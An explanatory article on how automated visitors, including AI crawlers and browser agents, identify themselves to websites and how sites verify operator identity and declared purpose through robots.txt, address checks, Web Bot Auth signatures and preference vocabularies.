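# Verifying the declared purpose of AI agents that identify themselves to online services

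## What an automated visitor tells a website about itself

Automated visitors are programs that request pages from websites. Search engines have run them since the 1990s to build their indexes. AI companies now run them too, to gather text for training models, look up sources for an answer, or carry out a task for one person, such as a purchase. The companies or people that run these programs, called operators, often name each program and publish its purpose, and websites act on what they publish. A newspaper may let in a search engine's program because the search engine sends readers back. It may turn away a program that collects training text because that program sends none. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), a proposal for machine-readable access terms, notes that fetches for training bring no readers by design. An operator can therefore gain by misstating a program's purpose, and the newspaper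 has to decide how much of the operator's account to believe.

### The request and its user-agent string

A visit consists of one or more requests. For each request, the visiting program (the client) sends a few lines of text, and the website's computer (the server) sends back a page or an error code. Both follow HTTP, the web's basic protocol. The first line of a request names an action, usually GET, and a page. The header lines that follow each have a label and a value. They give details such as the site's name and the languages the client prefers. The value labelled User-Agent, called the user-agent string, names the software. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current standard, includes an example in which the string is curl/7.64.1, the name and version of a command-line tool.

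The standard defines no header for the purpose of a visit. Fielding and colleagues present this as a design choice, writing that servers "do not need to be aware of each client's purpose" and that the same general-purpose software can therefore work in many settings.

Whoever writes or configures the client chooses its User-Agent string, which consists of one or more product names with optional version numbers and comments. The HTTP standard recommends sending the string but lets users switch it off. It also discourages programs from using another product's name, but treats this as a matter of compatibility. If a client poses as a different one, the server may assume that the user wants the pages it would send to that other client. The practice has a long history, and almost every browser still starts its string with Mozilla/5.0 as a compatibility token, according to MDN's *User Agent*, a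 reference page for web developers.

Companies on several sides of this traffic agree that a visitor's account of itself can be false. Cloudflare, which sits between websites and their visitors as a content delivery network and sells bot management, warns in the documentation for its own remote-browser service that any client can send any user-agent string. *AI web crawler*, a glossary entry from the browser and search engine company Brave, describes a crawler's account of itself as "a promise rather than proof".

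An automated client should also send an HTTP From header with the email address of the person responsible for it, so that a site can complain when something goes wrong. Fielding and colleagues advise servers against using that address to control access, since anyone who sees the request can read it.

### robots.txt

Websites have their own way of addressing automated visitors. In 1994 crawlers were overwhelming the site of a webmaster named Martijn Koster, who proposed that sites post a file of instructions for them. According to *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the convention worked as an informal standard for more than twenty years and became a proposed internet standard in 2022. The file always has the name robots.txt and sits at the top level of the site. A short one might look like this:

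```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

This site's owner asks GPTBot not to fetch anything and lets OAI-SearchBot fetch everything. The asterisk covers every crawler without a group of its own, which may fetch all pages except the drafts. If two rules match the same page, the crawler follows the longer, more specific one. If the file does not exist, a crawler may fetch anything. If a server error prevents the crawler from getting the file, it must treat the whole site as closed.

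These "musts" bind only a program whose operator has decided to follow the standard. The crawler downloads robots.txt, looks up its own name, and works out for itself which pages are open. The server does not check the crawler's requests against the file, and it delivers a disallowed page like any other unless the owner has set up a separate barrier. In the standard itself, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, Koster, Illyes and colleagues write that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules and that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". They recommend passwords and similar measures to owners who need real control, and they warn that listing a private path in a public file reveals it.

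The 2022 standard also limits rules to allowing or disallowing a path for a named crawler, so a rule cannot permit a page for search and refuse the same page for training. A site can express a preference about purposes only where operators use different crawler names for different purposes. Koster and colleagues recommend that a crawler's identification string describe its purpose, and their example does this by linking to a web page that explains what the crawler does.

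### Crawlers, user-triggered fetchers and browser agents

Those names belong to different kinds of programs. A crawler follows links or lists of addresses and visits pages on its operator's schedule rather than at a user's request. A user-triggered fetcher retrieves a page in response to a person's request, such as when a chatbot user pastes in a link or asks a question that needs a fresh source. Google makes a similar distinction, describing fetchers as programs that typically make a single request on behalf of a user.

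Operators disagree about whether robots.txt applies to user-triggered fetchers. Google writes that its own generally ignore the file because a user requested the fetch. OpenAI writes that the rules "may not apply" to its fetcher, ChatGPT-User. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*, a trade-press report, OpenAI removed its earlier language about compliance on 9 December 2025. Anthropic lets sites block its equivalent, Claude-User, through robots.txt. The question is whether such a fetch counts as the person's own visit or the company's. A person using an ordinary browser never consults robots.txt, which favours Google's view. But the company's software makes the request, and the person may never see the page.

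A browser agent is an AI system that operates a web browser for a user, clicking, typing, filling in forms and sometimes making purchases. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) points out that such agents can reach the passwords, email and financial accounts stored in the browser. An agent may therefore look like a returning customer to a site. According to *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise these agents, they are much harder to tell from people than older bots are, because they run real browsers and do things people do.

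Some browser agents identify themselves by name. Google introduced Google-Agent in March 2026, according to its *Changelog*, for agents that run on Google's own machines and act on users' requests. These agents send an ordinary Chrome user-agent string with "Google-Agent" and a link added. Anthropic uses Claude-Agent for the browsers it hosts. Neither company's description covers agents that work inside the browser on a user's own computer.

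### Separate names for separate purposes

OpenAI's documentation lists four programs, each with a name that identifies its declared purpose. GPTBot collects pages that OpenAI may use to train its models. OAI-SearchBot collects pages to show in ChatGPT's search results. ChatGPT-User fetches pages when a user's question or instruction requires them, and OAI-AdsBot checks pages that advertisers have submitted. A site can allow OAI-SearchBot and disallow GPTBot, as in the file above, and OpenAI treats the two settings as independent.

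Anthropic also uses a separate name for each purpose: ClaudeBot for training, Claude-SearchBot for search and Claude-User for users' requests. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of startups' robots.txt files, also lists Perplexity's separate names for search and users' requests. The survey was done by a company that sells measurements of visibility in AI answers.

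Automated visitors often don't include their purpose in the request. GPTBot's user-agent string contains some browser-like text, the bot's name, a version number and a link, but not the word "training". To learn what GPTBot is for, the site's owner has to read OpenAI's documentation and trust that it is accurate and current.

A crawler's name also doesn't always show how its operator will use the pages. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both, to avoid fetching the same pages twice. This isn't deceptive, because the owner has agreed to both uses, but a visit that the site logs as search may also supply training text. Google-Extended is a name that a site can put in robots.txt to limit some uses of its pages by Google's generative models. Mehri and colleagues explain that it doesn't change what Googlebot, the company's main crawler, collects.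 The site's owner sees the same visits either way and relies on Google to handle the pages differently afterwards.

### Four claims in one visit

An automated visitor can declare who operates it, which person or organisation it acts for, why it is visiting, and what will happen to the data afterwards. Different people are in a position to know whether each of these claims is true.

The operator's identity is already settled when the request is made, and it leaves traces that a site can examine, such as the network address. The operator also knows whom the agent is acting for, but the site usually does not unless the user logs in. Chowdhury distinguishes an agent fetching for a service, such as an answer engine that needs a source, from an agent fetching for a particular person, who may hold a subscription that the agent should be able to use. The two look alike from outside. The purpose of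 the visit depends on the operator's plans and systems, though a site can sometimes see behaviour that fits the declared purpose badly, as when a supposed shopping assistant downloads ten years of archives.

Later use is the hardest of the four to verify because it has not happened yet. An operator may state its intentions honestly, then change its policy a year later while it still has the pages in storage. Chowdhury describes the technical limit: "Once content leaves the origin, HTTP cannot govern its use."

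Suppose a newspaper publishes an article about a recall of faulty washing machines, and four clients request it on the same morning. OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot are real. The shopping agent is invented, and its string contains a product name and the words "shopping assistant for a user". The research client is modelled on the one that Mehri and colleagues used, which sent a string identifying the research and linking to a description of it. (Theirs asked only for robots.txt files.)

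| Declared purpose | Who operates it | For whom it acts | What the visit is for | What happens to the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search (OAI-SearchBot) | In the string | No claim | In the name | No claim in the request |
| Training (GPTBot) | In the string | No claim | Only in OpenAI's documentation | Only in OpenAI's documentation, as a possibility |
| Shopping (invented) | Product name only | "A user", without a name | In the string | No claim |
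| Research (modelled on Mehri and colleagues) | On the linked page | No claim | In the string | On the linked page, if anywhere |

All four requests are for the same page and use the same GET command, and the newspaper's server can answer them with identical text. None of them contains all four claims or anything about how the text will be used later.

The purpose declared in the training request can only be carried out after the visit. GPTBot downloads the article, and OpenAI decides later whether to use the text in a training run. The shopping agent, by contrast, may finish its errand within minutes. The newspaper could in principle watch it look for a replacement machine, but the string doesn't show whether the agent's operator keeps a copy of the article. The word "research" is broad even when it is accurate. Mehri and colleagues were doing research, and they disclose that their company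 sells a related product. A publisher that assumed the word meant university research would be wrong, even though nobody had misled it.

### Three ways a declaration can fail

Misdeclaration is the general word for an untrue or missing account of a visit, and it takes three forms.

Impersonation means sending requests under another operator's name. If an unknown company's program requests the recall article with GPTBot's user-agent string, it misidentifies its operator. The newspaper would then infer the program's purpose from OpenAI's documentation, which has no bearing on what the unknown company intends.

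Undeclared automation means visits by software that does not identify itself as automated. The newspaper receives an ordinary browser's user-agent string and takes the visitor for a reader. HTTP never strictly required visitors to declare that they are automated. Fielding and colleagues note that a user agent need not have a human operating it, and they list light bulbs and household appliances among the examples.

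False purpose means that a visitor misstates what its visit is for, whether or not it gives its real name. An operator could send its own crawler under its own name, declare that the visit is for search, and collect the article only for training. Every detail about the sender would be accurate. The newspaper would have to detect the false statement from the crawler's behaviour or from how the text was later used. Behaviour may not be enough, because search and training crawlers both download pages in bulk and can behave alike.

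Some conduct that annoys site owners falls outside all three. A crawler that gives its real name and purpose and then fetches a page that robots.txt disallows has ignored a request, but its declaration was true. A mixed-purpose crawler, which collects pages for several uses, also makes a true declaration if its operator has disclosed those uses.

### Digital signatures

Public-key signatures are a well-understood remedy for impersonation. An operator generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. To sign a message, the operator's software uses the text and the private key to compute another number, the signature, which is sent with the message. Anyone can then run a standard calculation on the message, the signature and the public key, which succeeds only if the holder of the matching private key signed exactly that text. Nobody can work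 out the private key from the public one in any practical amount of time. A website that knows OpenAI's public key could therefore tell a request that OpenAI signed from one that merely contains the word GPTBot. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, applies this method to web requests. An operator can sign a statement of purpose as easily as a name. According to Chowdhury, the signature then proves who made the statement and that nobody altered it on the way, but not whether the statement is true.

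## What identity checks can prove

Websites could verify a crawler's name from the network address of its requests long before anyone proposed signing requests with a cryptographic key. Neither method was designed to test what a visit is for. But a site has little reason to rely on a statement of purpose if it can't tell who made it, so it needs to verify the operator's identity first.

### Address lists and reverse DNS

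Each request arrives from an IP address, a number that locates a machine or network on the internet. The server sends the page back to that address, so a program can read the page only if it can receive traffic there. That makes an address much harder to fake than a user-agent string. If an operator publishes the addresses its crawler uses, a site can check whether a request containing the crawler's name came from one of them.

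Google publishes one such list for common crawlers like Googlebot, and others for special-purpose crawlers, user-triggered fetchers and agents. From a match, a site can learn which group a program belongs to, which is a rough guide to its behaviour. Google's common crawlers, for example, always obey robots.txt on automatic crawls, unlike its user-triggered fetchers. The lists do not distinguish visits by how Google later uses the page.

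Google was once reluctant to publish a list of Googlebot's IP addresses because, as Cutts (2006) explained in *How to verify Googlebot*, the addresses change and not everyone would know to check for new ones. A couple of years earlier, Google had moved Googlebot to different addresses and had struggled to warn the webmasters who had written the old ones into their software. Sites can now download Google's lists automatically, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

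Cutts instead recommended a check that uses the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into addresses. DNS also works in reverse, because whoever controls an address can publish a name for it. Suppose a request containing the name Googlebot arrives from 66.249.66.1. The site looks up the address and gets the name crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com. It confirms that the name belongs to googlebot.com, then looks up the name and gets back the original address.

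The site needs both lookups because different parties control the two records. The holder of an address writes its reverse record and can name somebody else's domain in it, but only Google can write the records for names under googlebot.com. When the two records agree, Google has in effect confirmed that the address is its own.

Both checks therefore establish that a request came from an address the operator has claimed, but not that the operator wanted the page. Some addresses on Google's lists, with names ending in gae.googleusercontent.com, serve websites that other companies run on Google's cloud service. If one of those websites fetched a news feed at a user's request, the address check would succeed and attribute the request to Google, although Google had not asked for the feed.

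Content delivery networks and hosting companies run these checks for many sites at once. According to Cloudflare's *IP validation*, the company either downloads an operator's list of IP addresses or collects the addresses that send a bot's user-agent string and looks them up in DNS. Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, the rules for its directory of recognised bots, prohibits operators from listing addresses that other services also use. This rule makes sense because a shared address doesn't identify a particular operator.

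### Why address checks fall short

Shared IP addresses are one of the main complaints in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), the current draft of Web Bot Auth, by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google. Many agents run on rented cloud machines. The cloud company publishes the machines' addresses as its own, and the agent's operator publishes some of the same addresses. Little in either list ties an address to the business renting the machine. An operator could buy a dedicated block of addresses, but Meunier and Major describe this as expensive, slow and requiring specialist knowledge. The block may also have a bad reputation from a previous owner.

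One objection to user-agent strings, besides how easy they are to copy, is that the same string has to serve two purposes. If an agent runs Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Chrome, its string may need to identify the browser as Chromium so that pages display properly, and also tell sites that the visitor is an agent.

Third, an agent can agree on a password with each site. This can work between a few partners, but it does not scale to the whole web, and every additional site that holds the password makes it less secure and harder to replace.

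When Cloudflare first proposed signatures in May 2025, it noted that several services within one company, or many people using a privacy service, may share an IP address. Blocking that address shuts out all of them. Nottingham (2025), in a draft on uses for bot authentication, writes that a signature belongs to the bot itself, so a site can refuse one bot without affecting others at the same address.

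These objections matter more for some operators than for others. A company of Google's size can reserve addresses for its crawlers, and the DNS check has worked for Google for twenty years, but a start-up that rents machines by the hour can't reserve addresses. Site owners are affected too. In July 2025, *Web Bot Authentication Use Cases* (Needham and Craig, 2025) estimated that bots made about 23% of the requests to the BBC's main website, and said that inaccurate identification made the true scale hard to assess.

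### From proposal to working-group draft

In May 2025, Cloudflare proposed two ways for bots to identify themselves. They could sign individual requests, or they could use mutual TLS, a form of the web's standard encryption in which both the visitor and the site present certificates when the connection opens. Ordinary readers without a certificate would see an error they couldn't bypass, so Cloudflare suggested that bots first signal that they had a certificate. It preferred signed requests because they build on an existing standard and need no change to the encryption software.

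The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, formed a working group on verifying the identity of bots on 23 October 2025. Its charter, published in *WG Action* (2025), covers search crawlers, web archivers, crawlers for AI training and agents that act for end users. It excludes authenticating the end users themselves, assigning reputations to bots, and detecting bots that choose not to take part. It also excludes "defining a vocabulary for the intents of bots", which puts declared purpose outside the group's scope.

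The charter scheduled a finished specification for April 2026, but the group adopted its first draft five months later, on 1 September. Companies were already using earlier versions. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press history, the group had no documents of its own for about ten months while the protocol was in production. The September draft may still change.

### The standard underneath

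Web Bot Auth applies a general standard for signing web messages, *RFC 9421* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024). A request often passes through other companies' machines on its way to a site, and HTTP lets those machines alter it, for example by reordering the headers or adding new ones. A signature over the whole request would then fail even though nobody had done anything wrong.

RFC 9421 lets the sender choose which parts of a request to sign. The sender's software copies those parts, in a fixed format, into a short text called the signature base and signs it. The receiving server rebuilds this text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. The check fails if a signed part has changed in substance, but changes to other parts don't affect it.

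Backman and colleagues call their signing standard a toolkit that is "not sufficient" on its own to make an application secure. Anyone who builds on it must specify which parts of a message senders must sign, where servers can find the keys and which algorithms they should accept. Web Bot Auth makes those choices for automated visitors.

### The sample request

Under Web Bot Auth, a signed request has three extra headers. Signature contains the signature. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers and gives details about the key and timing. Signature-Agent gives the web address where the operator publishes its public keys.

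The signature must cover the Signature-Agent address and the site that the request is for, either by its name alone (which the standard calls the authority) or as part of the page's full address. Signature-Input must also contain four parameters:

- created, the time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970
- expires, the time after which servers should reject the signature
- keyid, a fingerprint that software computes from the public key, so that the operator cannot simply choose one
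- tag, which must read web-bot-auth, so that nobody mistakes the signature for one with another use

Meunier and Major include a sample request for a page at origin.example.com. Its signature is a placeholder, but the rest of the request shows what a minimal signature covers.

| Part of the request | Value in the sample | Does the signature cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Method | GET | No |
| Path | /path/to/resource | No |
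| Site (authority) | origin.example.com | Yes |
| User-agent string | Absent | No |
| Body | Absent | No |
| Signature-Agent | https://signer.example.com | Yes |
| created | 1700000000 | Yes |
| expires | 1700011111 | Yes |
| keyid | ba3e64== | Yes |
| tag | web-bot-auth | Yes |

Following the rules of RFC 9421, the signature base for this request has three lines. Dots replace the parts of the last line that repeat values from the table:

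```
"@authority": origin.example.com
"signature-agent";key="sig": "https://signer.example.com"
"@signature-params": (...);created=1700000000;expires=1700011111;...
```

The signature doesn't cover the request's method or path, so it would still verify if the method were POST, which submits data, or if the path led to a different page on the same site. It would fail if the request were sent to another site, or if its key address were changed or its expiry time extended.

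The signature base also omits the user-agent string. Cloudflare's 2025 version of the sample included one, a line of browser names followed by MyBotCrawler/1.1, but the signature didn't cover it either. In both versions, the signature would still verify if that string contained "shopping assistant" or "research", so it can't confirm a purpose that a site reads from the user-agent string.

Operators can sign more than the minimum. Meunier and Major recommend signing the method and the path or full address, to limit which requests a signature is valid for, but an operator that leaves them out still complies. To sign the body, an operator must add a header containing a digest, a short code computed from the contents. The draft does not require a digest because most automated requests have no body, and computing one would delay data that software could otherwise send immediately. An agent may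 also sign other headers, including one that states its intent.

OpenAI has signed more than the minimum. *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*, a guide from the bot-detection company Castle, reproduces an August 2025 request from Operator, as OpenAI's browser agent was then called. The signature covered the request's method and path as well as the site, so it would not have been valid on a request for a different page.

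### How a site finds the key and checks the signature

By default, the address in Signature-Agent is just a domain, and the operator publishes its public keys in a key directory at a fixed location on that domain, /.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory. The standards reserve that location for the domain's owner, so the owner is responsible for the keys in it. The draft also lets an operator give the full address of a key file elsewhere. Those keys are tied to that address but not necessarily to the domain's owner, because one domain can host many people's files.

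Suppose the newspaper with the washing-machine article receives a request built like the sample. Its server goes through these steps:

1. It reads the three headers and confirms that the tag is web-bot-auth.
2. It takes the address in Signature-Agent and looks for keys that it has already fetched from there. If it has none, it downloads the directory over an encrypted connection.
3. It selects the key that matches keyid.
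4. It builds the signature base from the request as it arrived and checks the signature with that key.
5. It checks that the signature has not expired.

In their draft, Meunier and Major distinguish three outcomes. A request is verified if every check passes, invalid if a check fails, and unverified if the server could not get the information it needed, perhaps because the directory was offline. An unverified request may be genuine, and they advise sites to treat this result as one signal among several.

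The server must store each key with the address it came from and look up the two as a pair. Otherwise it could attribute a request to one company when the request was signed with a key from another company's directory. The first company could not notice or stop this, because the server would never have consulted that company's directory.

An operator's lasting identity is its address rather than its key, so the operator can replace its keys. It adds a new key to its directory, starts signing with it, and later removes the old one. Sites that already recognised the address continue to do so. In the draft's sample directory, each key is valid for 30 days.

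Removing a key takes effect slowly. Servers keep copies of directories to avoid downloading them for every request, and the sample directory lets them keep a copy for a day. If a thief stole the private key, a server that had just refreshed its copy could keep accepting the thief's signatures for almost 24 hours after the operator removed the key. Meunier and Major state that the protocol has no revocation, meaning no way to tell every site at once that a key is no longer good. They suggest short signature lifetimes as the only faster remedy, which helps against copied signatures but doesn't stop a thief who holds the key from producing new ones.

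### Copied requests

A genuine signature doesn't prove that the signer sent the request, because anyone who sees a signed request can copy its signature and reuse it before it expires. This is known as replay. The possible damage depends on what the signature covers. A copy of the sample's signature would work for any page on the same site, while a copy of the OpenAI signature would work only for the same page.

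The signature's lifetime also matters. The sample's signature expires 11,111 seconds (just over three hours) after signing, well within the draft's recommended maximum of 24 hours. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* advises bot operators that "a minute is often sufficient", but its own example a few paragraphs later lasts an hour, as did the OpenAI signature. The demonstration code that Cloudflare published in 2025 used five minutes. With a very short lifetime, a genuine request may fail if it arrives late or if the two computers' clocks disagree.

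Another defence is a nonce, a random value that the sender uses only once. A server that stores the nonces it has seen can reject repeats. The draft doesn't require nonces. Cloudflare recommends including them but relies on short lifetimes instead of checking them.

Encryption hides requests from most outsiders, so companies that handle decrypted traffic for a site are best placed to copy a signature. Some engineers consider this a serious gap. Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, told the IETF's HTTP group that he and a colleague feared the mechanism "may be insufficient for the security of the use case". Hoyland and Patton (2025), in *HTTP Signature Component for TLS Channel Binding*, proposed tying each signature to a single encrypted connection, so that it would be invalid on any other. The September draft does not include their proposal.

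### What a valid signature proves

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves only that "a holder of a key that URL publishes signed the covered message". For the sample, this means that someone with a private key matching one in signer.example.com's directory signed a message for origin.example.com with the given creation and expiry times. Because a signed message can be replayed, the signature doesn't prove that the signer sent this particular request.

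The draft lists three things that a valid signature leaves open, and assigns all of them to the site's own policy.

An agent's signature leads to a web address, but the site has to learn from another source which company is behind that address. Google states in its documentation that its signed agents use https://agent.bot.goog, so a site that trusts the documentation can connect that address to Google. With an unfamiliar address, the site learns only that it is dealing with the same party as last time, which still lets it keep a record of how that party behaves.

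A signature also does not show that the agent is benign. A malicious operator can publish a key directory and sign every request correctly. If sites block its address, it can set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this and write that the protocol is for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

The third open question is whether the request is authorised. In the draft's example, an agent belonging to a user named Alice fetches a page through another company's remote browser. The agent and the browser both sign the request, and the browser's signature also covers the agent's. The site can tell that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not whether the agent gave the browser permission to act for it. The protocol also does not authenticate Alice.

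Identity checks often show who operates an agent but not who is using it. According to Rijo, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run agents, signs browser traffic with its own key, and Amazon plans separate keys for its customers. Until then, a valid signature identifies Amazon's service but not the customer whose agent is visiting. Cloudflare's directory now labels a bot "direct" if a single operator controls it and "intermediary" if many end users can direct it.

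Signatures therefore guard against impersonation, within limits, but can't show whether an agent's declared purpose is true. The draft recommends separate keys for agents that an operator wants to distinguish. If OpenAI signed requests from GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot this way, a site could reliably tell them apart but would still have only OpenAI's statement of what each one does. Cloudflare counts it as a breach of its rules when a verified bot's traffic doesn't match the purpose its operator disclosed, but it has to examine the traffic to find such a breach because the signature would be valid either way.

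### Who signs and who checks

When Cloudflare announced its proposal in May 2025, an OpenAI engineer said that OpenAI already signed all of Operator's requests. *Web Bot Auth*, a guide from Fingerprint, which also sells bot detection, lists the browser agent providers Browserbase and Manus among the other signers. It lists Cloudflare, Amazon Web Services and Akamai among the companies that support the protocol on the receiving side. According to Vercel's *Bot Management*, the hosting company also checks signatures, along with IP addresses and DNS records. Rijo reports that Visa and Mastercard built schemes for purchases by agents on the same foundation in October 2025.

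In *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, published in May 2026, Google says that only some of its agents sign their requests, and that those agents do not yet sign every request. It advises sites to keep checking IP addresses, DNS records and user-agent strings as well. Its stated reasons for caution are that the standard may still change and that websites have built decades of systems and policies around the older checks.

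Cloudflare's position is unusual because it co-wrote the draft and also checks signatures for many sites. The draft is meant to work between parties with no prior relationship, but operators must register their key directories with Cloudflare before it treats their bots as verified. Critics warn that such arrangements could strengthen gatekeepers. Cloudflare also still accepts IP address lists and reverse DNS as verification, so a bot labeled "verified" may not sign its requests.

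The software also lags behind the text. Earlier versions of the protocol put a bare web address in Signature-Agent, but the September draft requires a label before the address, such as sig in the draft's sample. Cloudflare's documentation from late August 2026 specifies the old form and warns that messages in the new form will fail. Taken literally, Cloudflare would reject a request built like the draft's sample. Google's agents send the new form, with the label g.

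### Requests without a signature

Most web requests have no signature. A site can't tell from a missing signature whether the sender is a person or a program, or whether it is trying to hide. Meunier and Major write in their draft that the absence of a signature gives a site no grounds for treating the request differently. The site remains free to set its own policy.

Signatures offer limited protection against impersonation while adoption is incomplete. Suppose a newspaper receives two unsigned requests with the name Google-Agent, one from Google and one from an impostor. A signature would have confirmed the real one, but Google signs only some of its agent's requests, so the newspaper can't treat a missing signature as evidence of an impostor. It has to check the IP address instead, as Google tells sites to do.

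An operator could make a missing signature informative by publicly committing to sign every request. If OpenAI's statement about Operator held without exception, an unsigned request using that name would be suspect, though this evidence would be only as reliable as OpenAI's record of signing its requests. Such a commitment doesn't help with a program that uses an ordinary browser's user-agent string and names no operator. A service has no key directory or published address list to check it against, and Web Bot Auth doesn't require the program to identify itself.

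## What published protocols do with a stated purpose

There are now several machine-readable ways to state the purpose of an automated visit, besides the user-agent string and the operator's web pages. Most are drafts or experiments from 2025 and 2026. Operators use some of them to describe their own visits, and site owners use others to state their preferences. The two kinds are easy to confuse because both use words like "search" and "training".

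### The Signature Agent Card

A key directory gives a site the keys an operator signs with but doesn't describe the operator's program. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a companion file that does, the Signature Agent Card. The operator publishes the card at its own web address and can point to it in signed requests. Two of the authors work at Cloudflare and one at Amazon. When last revised, on 27 October 2026, the proposal was still an individual draft, not an IETF working group draft.

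The card is a JSON file, a list of labels and values that software can read. These lines from the draft's sample describe the agent's behaviour:

```
"rfc9309-compliance": false,
"trigger": "fetcher",
"purpose": "search",
"targeted-content": "Cat pictures"
```

The trigger field is either fetcher (triggered by a user) or crawler. The purpose field describes how the operator intends to use the data it collects, and the draft doesn't list permitted values. The targeted-content field accepts any text, and its examples include ads verification and vulnerability scanning, which read more like purposes than kinds of content. The remaining field is a yes-or-no claim to follow robots.txt, and a missing value counts as no. All four fields are optional.

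The purpose field has become looser. In June, Guerreiro and colleagues recommended that operators take its value from a controlled vocabulary, such as the one the IETF is writing for AI preferences. Their sample card then had the value tdm, short for text and data mining. In October they replaced the recommendation with a note to themselves, in which they call the IETF's list "one possible vocabulary" and suggest letting the field hold several values. It currently holds one, so the operator of a crawler with several purposes would have to pick one or invent a term that covers them all.

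Guerreiro and colleagues also added a warning to the October revision. A valid card shows that whoever controls its web address published it, but everything it contains about behaviour is the operator's own claim, so sites "MUST NOT treat these values as verified behavior".

A request's signature covers the card's address but not its contents. An operator could later change the card's stated purpose from "search" to "training" without invalidating its existing signatures. A site that wanted to hold the operator to the original purpose would need a dated copy of the card.

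### A vocabulary for preferences

The IETF's AI-preferences group is writing its vocabulary for site owners and others with a say over a page, rather than for operators. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define three categories of use:

- train-ai: using a page to change the learned parameters of a generative AI model
- ai-use: using a page as input to a generative model when the user did not supply it directly, which includes most grounding
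- search: using a page in an application whose main purpose is to select items and direct users to them

The site allows or disallows each category with y or n. For example, `train-ai=n, search=y` disallows training and allows search. A category that the site leaves out counts as unknown. If two statements about the same page conflict, the stricter one normally applies.

The definition of search is the most detailed. Results must link to the page's original location, excerpts must help users judge whether a result is relevant, and generated summaries don't count as search. But permission for search also covers training AI models on the page, as long as only the search application uses those models and their output meets the same conditions. A site that sent train-ai=n, search=y could therefore have its pages used for training without anyone violating its stated preferences.

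Keller and Thomson write that their categories describe "concrete, observable outcomes" rather than a system's internal workings. This is plausible for search, since anyone can check whether a results page contains a link. Training fits the description less well, because it changes numbers inside a model that the site's owner never sees.

The vocabulary is also unfinished. One open question is whether a user who pastes a link into a chatbot has supplied the page "directly", which would take the fetch out of the ai-use category. Keller and Thomson's December 2025 revision gave August 2026 as the date for sending the text on for publication, but the September 2026 revision still has a notice that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus. Keller and Thomson write that preferences are "not a security mechanism", and even a finished version would not oblige anyone to follow them.

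Sites use these terms to state their wishes, but an operator could also use them in its Signature Agent Card to describe its own purpose. That could be more exact than using the same words without definitions. An operator that declared "search" in this sense would be promising links, limited excerpts and no generated summaries, and a site could catch it breaking any of those promises. But the vocabulary has no term for shopping, checking advertisements or academic research.

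### Signed statements of purpose

A card describes an agent in general, but the Web Bot Auth draft also allows for a statement about a single visit. Meunier and Major mention that an agent could add a header "expressing its intent" and sign it with the rest of the request. They don't specify a name or permitted values for the header, and the working group's charter puts a vocabulary of intents out of scope. A site can also ask for signatures by answering a request with a 403 error and a list of the parts it wants signed. The newspaper with the washing-machine article could in principle withhold the article until a visitor signed a statement of purpose.

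A single signature would cover such a header, the site's name and the time of signing. The operator could not alter the header afterwards, as it could the purpose on a card, and the newspaper could keep the header as a record of what the operator declared that day.

Chowdhury's terms.txt connects a signed statement of intent to a price. A site publishes terms for each path and purpose, the agent signs its intent, and the two can negotiate payment through HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". The exchange also produces signed receipts. If the newspaper admitted search crawlers for free and charged for training, an operator that wanted training text would save money by declaring search as its purpose.

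### Cloudflare's labels

Cloudflare has developed its own labels, and some of them are already in use. Its Content Signals are preferences that a site adds to robots.txt. The first version had three fields, including search and ai-train. On 1 July 2026 the company began testing a fourth, called use. As Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, explain, it expresses what the site's owner wants a bot to keep and reshare. It has three values:

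- immediate: interact with the page, but store and reuse nothing
- reference: index the page, quote excerpts and link back
- full: summarise and reproduce the page

Customers who let Cloudflare manage their robots.txt now have this line in the file:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes,ai-train=no,use=reference
```

The IETF's vocabulary would express the first two preferences as search=y, train-ai=n, so a crawler that honours both systems has to recognise both spellings.

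Operators can also use the same three values to declare their own purpose. Cloudflare proposes putting them in Forwarded, an existing header that intermediaries use to report details that would otherwise be lost when they pass a request on. In Lee and Becker's example, `Forwarded: for="openai";use="reference"`, the first field attributes the request to OpenAI and the second means that OpenAI will index, excerpt and link to the content. Cloudflare intends this for platforms that run agents for thousands of customers. A site that accepts the header has to trust the platform to name its customer correctly and the customer to state its purpose honestly. Lee and Becker concede that the scheme may work only for users who can accept being identifiable.

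Cloudflare also labels bots itself. Its database, BotBase, sorts known bots into eleven behaviour classes, including Search, Agent, Training, Transact (checkout actions for a user), Data Collection (such as price scraping) and Ads Verification. A mixed-purpose crawler receives every class that applies to it. Cloudflare's blocking defaults, which changed in September 2026, depend on the Search, Agent and Training classes.

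Cloudflare and the IETF's group define search differently. Cloudflare's Search class includes crawling to build databases for grounding, while Keller and Thomson's definition for the IETF group excludes generated summaries. The operator of an answer engine could therefore declare its crawler's purpose as search, and the declaration would be true under Cloudflare's definition but false under the IETF group's. Until a site and an operator share a definition, they may be unable to agree on whether a declaration is false.

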